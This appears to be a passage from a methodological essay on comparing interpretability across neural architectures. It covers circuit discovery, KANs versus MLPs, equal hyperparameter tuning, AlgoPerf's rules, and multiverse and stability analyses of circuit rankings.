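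The choice of discovery method matters about as much as the choice of model. On GPT-2 Small, Seth and colleagues also tested two methods closely related to EAP-IG on the indirect object task. All three methods had perfect patching scores, but their scores with zeros were 0.883, 0.698 and 0.217, a range nearly as wide as the one across the six families. Nobody has checked whether the families would rank in the same order with another method. A fourth method, ACDC, scored only 0.039. Seth and colleagues attribute its poor results to the fixed circuit size, because ACDC normally sets the size itself.

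A uniform test may also fail to give a usable result for some models. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes an experiment that patches activations at different depths to find where a model prepares an intermediate result. Because the models have different numbers of layers, the comparison measures depth as a fraction of the network. Two large models gave similar readings, 0.56 to 0.66 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.60 for gemma-4-31B. Llama-3.1-8B gave no reading because its accuracy had too little room to fall. It solved the task only 61% of the time before patching, compared with 97% for gemma-4-31B. The paper treats the missing reading as a limit of the test, whereas a ranking would have put Llama last.

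### Networks with a curve on every connection

Some architectures are meant to be interpretable by design. Their inventors usually train both sides of the comparison or borrow a published baseline, so it matters what the baseline received. The Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) is a well-known example. It is an alternative to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard network in which each unit adds up weighted inputs and applies a fixed function σ:

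MLP: yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ)

KAN: yⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

In a KAN, each connection has its own learned curve φ instead of a single weight, and the units only sum their inputs. A person can plot each curve and perhaps recognise it as a sine or a squaring function.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KAN*, describe how to make a KAN readable. The researcher trains a large network with a sparsity penalty, prunes it, and replaces the remaining curves with the best matches from a list of formulas. In an earlier version of the paper, *KAN* (2024), this pruning reduced a network for a formula with four inputs to exactly the units the formula requires. These steps also need tuning. *A Genetic Algorithm-Based Approach for Automated Optimization of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) calls the pruning labour-intensive and notes that its settings may vary from one dataset to another.

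In their main mathematical example, Liu and colleagues predicted a property of knots from 17 others. Their KAN had about 200 parameters and was right 81.6% of the time, and a drawing of it showed which inputs mattered. The MLP they compared it with had about 300,000 parameters and was right 78% of the time. It came from an earlier DeepMind study, in which researchers used a separate attribution method to find the same important inputs, and it had not been through the KAN's simplification steps. The example shows that a KAN can be small and readable, but not that a small MLP would be harder to read if it were trained with a sparsity penalty and pruned with the same care.

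Matching the two designs by size is also complicated. In an example from *PowerMLP* (2024), a KAN with 24 parameters needs 564 arithmetic operations per input, while an MLP with 25 parameters needs 36. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared accuracy both at equal parameter counts and at equal operation counts. On eight formula-fitting tasks, KANs were better on seven when parameters were equal, but when operations were equal they were better on two, worse on one and about even on the rest. MLPs were generally better on images, sound, text and tabular data.

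The search was unequal in the KANs' favour. For tabular data, the listed settings give 12 times as many configurations for KANs as for MLPs, and Yu and colleagues plotted the best results at each size. MLPs still won on six of the eight tabular datasets, so the extra search for KANs cannot explain the MLPs' lead. On the formulas, KANs had twice as many configurations and won, so the extra search may have helped them. When Yu and colleagues gave the MLP an activation function with the same type of learned curve that KANs use, it matched or beat the KAN on every formula. They did not measure interpretability.

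### A matched test of KANs in language models

Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, trained small transformers that differed mainly in whether their feed-forward layers were MLPs or KANs, using the same data, number of steps, batch size and optimiser settings. For the KANs, they took the 50 most active curves in each layer and counted how many a simple formula could fit almost perfectly.

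The result depended heavily on grid size, the number of intervals in each curve. More intervals let a curve take more complicated shapes.

| Grid size | Curves that a simple formula fits | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 0.288 |
| 5 | 18.7% | 0.312 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 0.371 |

A single hyperparameter therefore changed the interpretability score by a factor of seven. Alves and Vicente describe the three losses as comparable, although the last is 29% higher than the first. At grid size 2, every curve is a mixture of six basic shapes, so most of the score comes from the KAN's design, and even an untrained KAN reached about 63%. Training added about 30 points. Alves and Vicente found nearly the same scores on a second body of text.

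They also tested whether KANs are easier to prune, and this time the baseline got more than one method. These are the increases in loss after removing part of the feed-forward layers:

| Method | 30% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|
| KAN, least active curves | 0.008 | 0.021 |
| MLP, least active neurons | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| MLP, neurons with the smallest weights | 0.07 | 0.54 |

If Alves and Vicente had tried only the last method on the MLP, the KAN would have seemed about 26 times better at 40%. With a method that suited the MLP, the two were close. They conclude that a KAN's curves are useful for inspection because each is an exact, separate part of the computation, but that tolerance of pruning is not unique to KANs.

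### What the ParityTransformer's baseline received

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* introduces the ParityTransformer, which passes the input of every feed-forward layer through a built-in sparse dictionary. Only 48 features can be active for each token, and a fixed formula sets their directions. The ParityTransformer and its baseline, a dense model with SAEs, both have 1.3 billion parameters. They reached almost the same loss, 2.842 for the ParityTransformer after 20 billion training tokens and 2.828 for the dense model after 3 billion. The paper estimates that a ParityTransformer takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense model of similar ability, far less than a weight-sparse model takes.

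The researchers tried to make the comparisons fair. They allowed 48 active features on each side, tested four types of SAE in one experiment, and chose the layer to test separately for each model. When testing how well features could find corrupted training documents, they tried the same 16 retrieval settings for both kinds of feature and kept the best for each. But the SAEs in that test seem to come from the ParityTransformer itself, so the test compares two tools on one model rather than two architectures.

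The two sides received different treatment in other respects:

| Choice | ParityTransformer | Dense model with SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training goals | Two, which had raised interpretability scores in early tests | None |
| What counts as one edit | Deleting, rescaling or replacing a feature | Setting one feature to its target value |
| Where steering applies | Many layers | One layer |

The paper's main causal test counts the edits needed to change the model's answer, so the definition of an edit matters. Replacing a feature removes one and adds another, which would take two edits in an SAE. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits on all three tasks, but some of that difference may come from how edits are counted.

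The choice of layer could also have hurt the dense model, even though the rule was the same for both models. The researchers chose layers by patching every token in the prompt but made their edits only at the last token. On two of the tasks, the rule picked layer 1 for the dense model and layers 6 and 10 for the ParityTransformer. In a prompt such as "The nurse said that", the information about the nurse may not have reached the last word by layer 1, in which case an edit there could do little. Choosing layers by patching only the last token would show how much this matters.

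For steering, the researchers used the approach that had worked better for each model in early experiments. This is fairer than using the same approach for both if the two searches were equally thorough, but the paper does not report whether they were. The best scores for introducing a concept were about 0.23 for the ParityTransformer and 0.18 for the baseline, on a scale from 0 to 2. On SAEBench, the ParityTransformer was slightly better at sparse probing, scoring 0.802 against 0.786 for a TopK SAE, and had almost no feature absorption. It was worse on automated interpretability, scoring 0.796 against 0.859 for TopK and 0.891 for Matryoshka.

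According to the paper, repeating all the experiments would cost about $2,200, and total spending, including preliminary work, was under $15,000. Preliminary work may therefore have cost several times as much as the final runs. The paper doesn't report how much of the preliminary spending went into improving the baseline.

### Matched models from a shared base

A comparison can be unfair even when one team trains every model with the same training recipe. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares an ordinary small language model with four that route their predictions through named concepts. All five have the same main network, training length and learning rate schedule, but they range from 4.2 to 9.8 million parameters.

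Researchers who cannot train a model from scratch can still fine-tune one public model in several ways, which gives every version the same starting point. Szablewski and colleagues did this to compare ways of planting odd habits in models. Shuffling the training data barely changed their interpretability scores, but repeating the work on a second base model sometimes changed the ranking of the training methods. For the habit of preferring Italian food, one interpretability tool gave all the variants about the same score when it was applied to each model alone, but showed very large differences when it was used to compare each model with the original. A matched comparison can isolate the effect of a training method on one base model, but the ranking may not hold for another.

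## What does it mean to tune two models equally?

A team that trains both models can give them the same data and training length, but it still has to decide how much to tune each one. "Equal" tuning can mean trying the same number of configurations, using the same amount of compute or spending the same number of hours, and each is fair only under certain conditions.

### Five rules and where they fail

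The simplest rule is to try the same number of configurations for each model. This works if the models have similar hyperparameters, but it disadvantages a model that has more of them. Suppose that a third of each hyperparameter's range is good and that a configuration works only if all its values are good. With two hyperparameters, one random configuration in 9 works, so a search of 20 finds a working one 91% of the time. With five hyperparameters, only one in 243 works, and a search of 20 succeeds 8% of the time. The model with five would need about 570 configurations to have the same chance as the model with two. Leaving unimportant hyperparameters at their defaults reduces the problem, but researchers usually have to do some tuning to learn which ones are unimportant.

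Giving both models equal compute for tuning puts the one that needs more compute per run at a disadvantage. The sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained need at least 100 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so the compute for one sparse run would cover at least 100 dense runs. If both models' scores followed the same distribution, the best of 100 dense runs would beat the single sparse run 99% of the time. Equal compute suits someone who wants the most interpretable model possible within a fixed compute budget, but it is a poor way to find out whether sparse weights make a model easier to understand.

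A third rule is to keep changing hyperparameters until no change improves the result, as Wen and colleagues did for optimisers. In one example, AdamW's loss fell from 3.298 to 3.282 when they lengthened the warm-up (the period in which the learning rate rises) and to 3.263 when they halved the batch size, after which no change lowered it further. Under this rule, a model with more hyperparameters gets more runs. But nobody knows in advance how many runs the search will take, and Wen and colleagues found that the full search needed too much compute for their larger models. The search can also stop too early, because changing two settings together may help when changing either one alone does not.

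Researchers could instead spend the same number of hours on each model. But an hour of tuning achieves more when the researcher knows the method well, and people who propose a new architecture usually know it better than they know the baseline. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, cite earlier evidence that human skill strongly affects tuning. Hours are also hard to count. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, argue that measuring the effort behind a new method is nearly impossible. If a team tries 1,000 methods and publishes one that seems to need little tuning, choosing that method was itself a form of tuning.

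Running both models with default hyperparameters requires no further tuning, but one model's defaults may have been tuned more than the other's, and defaults may suit some tasks better than others. Dahl and colleagues tried 100 configurations of each of four optimisers on eight tasks. Every configuration did at least 17% worse on at least one task than the same optimiser's best configuration for that task. A difference between two models run with defaults may therefore reflect the defaults more than the models.

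### AlgoPerf's fixed budgets

Dahl and colleagues designed AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for training algorithms, partly to settle these questions with one set of rules. Entrants submit an algorithm, and the organisers measure how quickly it trains several kinds of neural network to a fixed target on identical hardware. The original tuning rules work as follows:

1. The entrant supplies a search range for each hyperparameter, which has to be the same for every task.
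2. For each task, the organisers try 20 configurations from those ranges and keep the one that reaches the target fastest.
3. They repeat this search five times and use the median time, which estimates what a typical user would get.
4. After entries close, they randomly choose a modified version of each task. An algorithm that fails on the modified version gets no credit for the original.

Algorithms that need no outside tuning compete in a separate contest. Any tuning they do themselves counts towards their running time, and their time limit was originally three times the usual one.

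The first rule makes the search range part of the method. Dahl and colleagues showed that the range affects results by testing AdamW with two ranges, one entirely inside the other. With 20 configurations from each, the narrow range did better on every task. On one image classifier, the error rate was 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the wide one. The rule also leaves the choice of range to people who know the method, whereas in most papers the inventors of a new method also choose the ranges for the methods they compare it with.

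*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first competition, which reduced each search from 20 configurations to five. Scoring the 11 externally tuned algorithms, including the baseline, still took 3,850 training runs. On one image task, three algorithms reached the target in at least one of their five searches but not in most of them, so a single search could have made them look reliable. The winner of the contest without external tuning would have come eighth among the externally tuned algorithms, which gives some idea of how much even five configurations can help.

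An interpretability benchmark could copy most of these rules. Supporters of each architecture would submit a training recipe and search ranges, and the organisers would try the same number of configurations for each. The organisers would choose the tasks for measuring circuits only after the recipes were final. This would reduce the advantage of uncounted development work, because a recipe refined on 20 familiar tasks would have to work on new ones. Agreeing on a target would be harder, because AlgoPerf can set an error rate for each task, but interpretability has no accepted equivalent.

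### Should a method rank lower if it is hard to tune?

Some methods do very well at a few settings and badly at most others. Researchers disagree about whether that should count against them.

Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, argue that comparisons of optimisers should take into account how hard each one is to tune. They define an optimiser as an update rule plus a probability distribution for its hyperparameters, and they compare the best result a user can expect at each tuning budget. On nine tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most reliable choice, even with large budgets. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) also compares optimisers at several budgets, starting with a single run. Its scoring favours stable methods, and it argues that an optimiser that needs ten seeds to tune would be impractical.

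Choi and colleagues compare each optimiser at its best. Momentum is a special case of Adam, so on this view, if Adam scores below momentum, the hyperparameter search is at fault, not Adam. Teja S and colleagues object that comparing only the best results assumes an almost unlimited tuning budget, which few users have. But they also reject ranking by ease of tuning alone, because an optimiser that performs equally badly at every setting would then come first.

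A tuning curve gives both sides the evidence they want. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tried 100 configurations of each of four optimisers on AlgoPerf's nine current tasks. Their score is the time limit divided by the measured or projected time to reach the target, averaged over the tasks, so a higher score means faster training.

| Optimiser | Hyperparameters searched | Configurations scoring 0.20 or less | Score with one configuration for all tasks | Score with the best configuration for each task |
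|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

In searches of up to five configurations, DiLoCo had the highest expected score because almost none of its configurations failed. NAdamW and Muon overtook it in longer searches. After all 100 configurations, NAdamW was best when one configuration had to be used for every task, and Muon was best when each task could be tuned separately. The number of hyperparameters explains only part of these differences. NAdamW had the fewest, yet most of its configurations did badly, perhaps because its search ranges were too wide.

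The relevant part of the curve depends on the interpretability claim being made. A claim that an architecture can have smaller circuits depends on the height at which its curve levels off. A laboratory that can afford to train only one large model would care more about the first few configurations. Lowering a model's interpretability score because it is hard to tune would mix these questions, so it is better to publish the whole curve.

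### What to tune for

Two models are not tuned equally if their searches are the same size but have different goals. Dahl and colleagues trained an image classifier with the same AdamW settings for 186,666 steps and for 233,333 steps, and the median error rates were 22.7% and 22.6%. A new optimiser tuned for speed could appear to save 20% of the steps when compared with the longer AdamW run, even though the shorter AdamW run would have saved just as many.

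Interpretability researchers usually tune for loss or accuracy. In 2021, Hattrick-Simpers, DeCost and colleagues showed how this can go wrong in *Aggressively optimizing validation statistics can degrade interpretability of data-driven materials models*. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to identify a class of metal alloys. One of the input features was a random number, so any explanation in which it was important had to be wrong. When they put no limit on the depth of the trees, which is standard practice, the random number often ranked among the most important features with each of the three importance measures they tried.

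For one of these measures, impurity importance, tuning only for validation accuracy selected forests that relied on the random feature. Hattrick-Simpers and colleagues then looked for forests that balanced good validation results against a small gap between training and validation results, and these forests did not rely on the random feature. The other two measures showed no clear pattern in which hyperparameters worked best, so this remedy may not work for them. Random forests are very different from language models, but the study shows that the most accurate configuration can have a misleading explanation.

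Tuning directly for the interpretability score has its own problems. The search may pick a model that is easy to explain because it does little, or a small circuit that is unfaithful to the model, as Drori found. A safer approach is to tune for interpretability but limit how far the other qualities can fall. For circuits, the search would choose the configuration c that solves:

minimise edges(c), subject to loss(c) ≤ L and faithfulness(c) ≥ F

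The researcher sets the limits L and F before the search and uses the same ones for both models. Four invented configurations of one model show how much the goal can matter:

| Configuration | Loss | Edges in circuit | Faithfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 400 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2.84 | 150 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 60 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 40 | 0.91 |

Tuning for loss selects configuration 1, and tuning for circuit size selects configuration 4, whose circuit is ten times smaller but whose loss is much worse. Among the configurations with a loss of 2.85 or lower, configuration 3 has the smallest circuit, but that circuit is unfaithful. If faithfulness must also be at least 0.85, the choice is configuration 2. A team that tuned its new model for circuit size and its baseline for loss could report a circuit ten times smaller than the baseline's, even if the two models were otherwise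 identical.

The choice of limits can affect the ranking. Reporting the smallest faithful circuit at several values of L shows whether one model has the smaller circuit at every level of loss tested or only at one. The search may also find circuits that pass the faithfulness test only because the test has weaknesses, so the final circuits should face a second test that the search did not use.

### Budgets that are equal only on paper

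*Winning by Peeking* compares an automatic tuning system, Orcetra, with two established ones, FLAML and AutoGluon. Orcetra won on 57% of 513 datasets, but it could overrun the nominal limit of 60 seconds per dataset. Its median running time was 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. It also chose its final model by test score, while the other two used only training data.

Orcetra's developers reran 143 of the datasets with an externally enforced time limit, an equal share of the machine for each system, and validation data for choosing the model. Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its lead over each rival was no longer statistically significant. The developers scored the same searches both ways and found that choosing by test score had added 4.8 percentage points. They attribute most of the other 20 points of the drop to unequal compute, but didn't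 measure its effect separately. An earlier test with a 30-second limit suggests that something else may have contributed, because Orcetra won on 78% of the datasets even though its median running time was almost the same as FLAML's.

Choosing hyperparameters by test score does less harm to a comparison when every model is tuned that way. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models, covering eight architectures on each of five image and text datasets, with 30 configurations in every search. When they tuned all the architectures on the test set, the architecture overtook a rival that had beaten it under validation tuning in only 2 of the 40 pairs of architecture and dataset. The number rose to 18 when they tuned one architecture on the test set and its rivals on validation data.

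The equivalent in interpretability research is tuning on the same neurons or tasks that supply the reported score. Fregonara and colleagues' results suggest that rankings could often survive this if both models get the same treatment. But the inflation varied by architecture, from 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points on one text dataset, a difference large enough to reverse a close ranking. Fregonara and colleagues also used random search, and a tuner that learns from earlier results, like the one Gao and colleagues used for pruning, might inflate scores more. In some comparisons, only one model may be tuned this way, as seems to have happened when Gao and colleagues refined their sparse recipe partly by circuit size.

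### A budget for two small models

Suppose a team wants to test whether a small weight-sparse transformer has smaller circuits than a dense one. It fixes the share of nonzero weights before the search, because a search that could change this share might settle on a nearly dense model. Kasimbeg and colleagues found a similar problem in AlgoPerf's 2026 results. The second-placed entry, nominally AdEMAMix, had such a long warm-up that it behaved like AdamW. An entry that made real use of AdEMAMix's extra component came twelfth out of 13.

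The team searches over learning rate, weight decay and batch size for both models, using ranges that suit each one. It sets limits for loss and faithfulness and uses three practice tasks for tuning. Someone outside the team chooses six new tasks for the final measurement.

| Stage | Step | Runs for each model | Runs for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Train 24 random configurations, one seed each | 24 | 48 |
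| Extraction | Take 6 of the trained models that meet the loss limit and try 16 pruning configurations on each of 3 practice tasks | 288 | 576 |
| Training | Retrain the configuration with the smallest faithful circuits from 5 new seeds | 5 | 10 |
| Extraction | Try 32 pruning configurations on each of the 5 retrained models and 6 new tasks | 960 | 1,920 |
| Training | Train one shared configuration from 5 seeds | 5 | 10 |
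| Extraction | Prune these 5 models with one shared pruning configuration on the 6 new tasks | 30 | 60 |
| Scoring | Score the 60 final circuits under 3 ablation rules | 180 | 360 |

In total, the plan takes 68 training runs, 2,556 pruning runs and 360 scorings. The team chooses the second step's six models at random from those that meet the loss limit, because taking the six with the lowest loss would be tuning for loss. It picks pruning configurations using one set of examples and measures the final circuits on another. The runs with shared configurations give the untuned gap, so the team can calculate how much of it remains after tuning.

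The team does not search over hyperparameters in the scoring stage, because adjusting the score separately for each model would mean measuring the models differently. The team chooses one ablation rule as the main one in advance and uses the other two to check whether the ranking depends on that choice.

The pruning search is the weakest part of the plan. Gao and colleagues used 256 attempts for each task, so the plan's 32 may be too few. The team should plot a tuning curve for each model's pruning runs and, if either model is still improving at 32 attempts, give both more. The training search is also small, since only six configurations of each model get an interpretability score. If there is money left, scoring more of the 24 configurations would help more than adding seeds.

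Five seeds are enough to confirm a large gap. If circuit size varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a log2 scale (an invented figure), the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two models' circuit sizes would extend by a factor of about 1.7 in each direction. Five seeds could then easily confirm a 16-fold difference, but not a 1.3-fold one.

### What to report

Readers cannot judge whether tuning was equal unless researchers describe how they tuned each model, and researchers often do not. Of 64 papers involving machine learning that three leading political science journals published between 2016 and October 2021, only 13 reported both the hyperparameters and how the researchers had tuned them.

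An interpretability comparison should report the following for each model, at the training and extraction stages:

- Every hyperparameter, whether the researchers searched over it or fixed it, with its range and starting value and where these came from.
- The number of configurations tried, including pilot runs, failed runs and any that earlier work contributed.
- The goal of the search, any limits on loss or faithfulness, and the data used to choose the winner.
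- The compute and running time actually used, as well as the limit.
- The winning configuration, and whether any of its values lies at the edge of the range.
- The score of every configuration tried, so that others can draw tuning curves.
- The result for each final seed.

For the scoring stage, a paper should give the prompts, thresholds, sample sizes and ablation rules, and list any alternatives the researchers tried before settling on them. It should also describe how much work went into developing the new model's recipe, even if only with a rough estimate such as "about six months, with circuit size checked weekly".

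## How can a sensitivity analysis test an interpretability ranking?

Tuning finds good settings for each model, but some choices have no best value. A researcher who measures circuit size has to pick an ablation rule and a target loss, and several options may be reasonable. A sensitivity analysis repeats the comparison with other defensible choices. To test a ranking, the researcher has to check whether the order of the models changes, not just their scores. If switching from mean ablation to zero ablation halves the size of both models' circuits, both scores change but the ranking stays the same.

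### Changing one choice at a time

In the simplest method, the researcher changes one choice in the main analysis, reruns the comparison for both models, and restores that choice before changing the next.

In an invented example, a researcher compares the circuits of models A and B and has three choices to make. Discarded components can take their average activation, an activation from another prompt (resampling) or zero. The divisor in layer normalisation can adjust to the ablated model or stay frozen at its value in the complete model. The target loss can be 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25. This makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 combinations, and for each one the researcher repeats the pruning search with equal tuning for both models. A's lead is

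log₂(B's edges / A's edges)

A lead of 1 means A's circuit has half as many edges as B's, and a negative lead means B's circuit is smaller.

| Ablation | Divisor | Loss 0.10 | Loss 0.15 | Loss 0.20 | Loss 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Adjusts | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Average | Frozen | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Resampled | Adjusts | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Resampled | Frozen | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
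| Zero | Adjusts | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Zero | Frozen | −1.7 | −1.9 | −2.1 | −2.3 |

Suppose the main analysis uses averages, an adjusting divisor and a loss of 0.15, which gives A a lead of 1.7. Changing one choice at a time takes six more comparisons, and A leads in all of them by 0.9 to 1.9. The researcher would conclude that the ranking is robust and miss the four combinations in which B wins, because they require changing two choices at once.

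### Running every combination

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed that psychologists run an analysis on every reasonable version of their data and report all the results. A multiverse analysis of the invented example runs all 24 combinations. A specification curve plots the results in order of size and marks the choices behind each one underneath.

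A has the smaller circuit in 20 combinations (83%) and B in 4 (17%). A's median lead is 1.0, with a range from −2.3 to 1.9. To find which choices change the winner, the researcher groups combinations that differ in only one choice:

| Choice varied | Groups that share the other two choices | Groups in which the winner changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 8 | 4 |
| Divisor | 12 | 4 |
| Target loss | 6 | 0 |

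The target loss never changes the ranking, and the other two choices change it only together. A's circuits are smaller unless discarded components are set to zero and the divisor is also frozen. Reporting that exception is more useful to readers than reporting the 83%.

A full grid requires a lot of computation when each combination needs its own tuned search. The plan for two small models in the previous section had 1,920 final pruning runs, and repeating them for 24 combinations would take 46,080. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) run only a selection of combinations and fit a statistical model to predict the results of the rest. They designed the method to explore the whole space instead of searching for its best point, and one of their test cases was the dispute over adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

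### Splitting the variance

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) measures how much of the variation in a result comes from each choice and from choices acting together. In a full grid, the effect of an option is the average result with that option minus the overall average. A's average lead is −0.6 with zeros and 0.6 overall, so the effect of zeros is −1.2. The effects of averages and resampling are 0.8 and 0.4. The mean of the three squared effects, about 0.75, is the variance due to ablation. The same calculation for the other choices, followed by whatever variance remains, gives these shares:

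| Source | Share of the variance in A's lead |
|---|---|
| Ablation | 51% |
| Divisor | 24% |
| Ablation and divisor together | 22% |
| Target loss | 3% |

Locatello and colleagues did an analysis of this general kind. In their regression, the method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores.

A Shapley value gives each choice a single number by dividing every joint effect equally among the choices involved. By this measure, ablation accounts for 61% and the divisor for 35%. These numbers are easier to report, but they don't show that the ranking reverses only when both choices change.

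Variance shares also depend on which options the researcher included. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two hyperparameters, each of which adds one point to the score at its best value and nothing otherwise. If one has two possible values and the other has ten, their variances are 0.25 and 0.09, although tuning either can raise the score by the same amount. Wever and colleagues propose measuring how much the best score rises when a researcher tunes one hyperparameter and leaves the others at their defaults. The two hyperparameters are equal by that measure, but the result depends on the defaults. In an interpretability comparison, this measure could identify which hyperparameters most need tuning in an under-tuned baseline.

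Neither version shows whether the winner changes. If A's lead were 3 units higher in every combination, the variance shares would not change, but A would win all 24.

### Why 24 results are not 24 votes

All 24 comparisons use the same two trained models, so the results are not independent. A lucky training seed could help A in every combination. This makes it meaningless to treat the results as 24 independent coin tosses, in which A would win 20 or more less than once in a thousand times.

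The count also depends on how finely the researcher divides each choice. Adding four more target losses between 0.10 and 0.25 would probably change the count to 40 out of 48, which looks stronger but adds almost no evidence. Adding a second kind of averaging that behaves like the first would raise A's share from 83% to 88%.

The independent units in this comparison are training runs. With five seeds for each model, the researcher can compute the whole grid for every seed and check how much A's median lead, or its lead in one important combination, varies between seeds. This variation shows how much the conclusion depends on chance in training, whereas its dependence on the analysis is measured by the share of combinations in which A leads.

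### How much circuits change

A small circuit is weak evidence of a simple mechanism if the method could easily have returned a different one. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

If one circuit has edges a, b, c and d and another has c, d and e, they share two of the five distinct edges, so their Jaccard index J is 0.4. Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no shared edges score 0. A difference in size also lowers the index. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits found with different seeds for the indirect object task had a median index of only 0.53, although 93% of the smaller circuit typically lay inside the larger one.

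Méloux and colleagues reran circuit discovery for three tasks on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, changing only the prompts:

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling, 100 times | 0.561 |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.790 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 |

For two circuits of 100 edges each, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72 edges. Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Even when Méloux and colleagues calculated an edge's effect exactly, it varied between prompts by about half its average size. The fast approximations that most researchers use varied more.

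Changing hyperparameters had larger effects. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on the instruction-tuned Llama model for the task of completing a year with a later one. Six gave circuits that disagreed with the complete model on about 20% of prompts, yet one of these circuits had an index of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. On the indirect object task, the index fell as low as 0.071, but every circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so none was a good explanation.

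Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have a mean pairwise index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, as a minimum, to be called stable. The average in their study falls well short of this. An index of 0.8 is also easier to reach for large circuits, because they overlap more by chance. Two random selections of 70% of the components would have an index of about 0.54, whereas the chance level for small circuits is close to zero. Seth and colleagues report 0.80 to 0.92 for six model families, but they kept 70% of the components and used three resamples.

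Circuits with different edges may still do the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but in every model above 70 million parameters, a core that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. A low index is therefore a reason to test each circuit on the other's prompts before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

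### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) changed the test while keeping the circuit fixed. They used a well-known circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had measured it as keeping 87% of the complete model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

The score rose when Miller and colleagues ablated single edges instead of whole nodes, and fell when they used resampled activations instead of averages. It also fell when they ablated at every token position instead of at the positions specified in the circuit. Ablating edges at the specified positions best matches the original hypothesis about the circuit, but it gave a median score well over 100%.

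Even the order of averaging mattered. Suppose the complete model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit's margin is 2 on both. Averaging the margins first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Taking each prompt's percentage first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%.

The choice of ablation rule changed the size of Drori's circuits about tenfold, and it can also reverse a ranking of models. In tests by Seth and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B's circuit scored far lower than Phi-2's when ablated activations were replaced with zeros, but slightly higher (1.000 against 0.977) when they were replaced with activations from contrasting prompts.

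### An overlap that came from breaking ties

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) held the trained models fixed and varied the analysis. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step in short logic proofs, then compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit.

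Many of the 1,024 heads had equal scores, so the overlap between the two lists depended on how the program broke ties. It took tied heads in numerical order, which favours the same heads in both models. This gave an average Jaccard index of 0.666 on proofs that both models solved, which would suggest that the models share a mechanism. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores had not changed. A separate analysis without ties gave 0.006, about what chance would produce. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a similar effect in ACDC, a method that removes edges one by one. Changing only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer led to substantially different circuits.

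Sheng and Fu also compared groups of connections instead of heads, and their results show why any stability score needs a random baseline. Extracting a circuit twice from the same model gave an index of 0.78 to 0.80, close to the standard that Méloux and colleagues suggest. But random selections of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77, so the high index was weak evidence of stability.

Rankings by circuit size were more stable. Sheng and Fu compared three ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning and ranked them by the share of components in their circuits. For the most compact type of circuit, the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction. For two broader types, it stayed the same whether they treated each head's query and key inputs jointly or separately, but for one of these types, raising the permitted loss from 0.04 to 0.08 changed the ranking. So a ranking by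 size can be stable under one choice but not another, and it can be stable even when the components in the circuit change.

### Thousands of analyses of one model

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is the largest multiverse analysis of circuits so far, but it covers a single model and task. It combined seven choices, including the discovery objective, ablation rule, metric and seed, into 15,840 analyses of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Fixed code turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter and how many components are involved.

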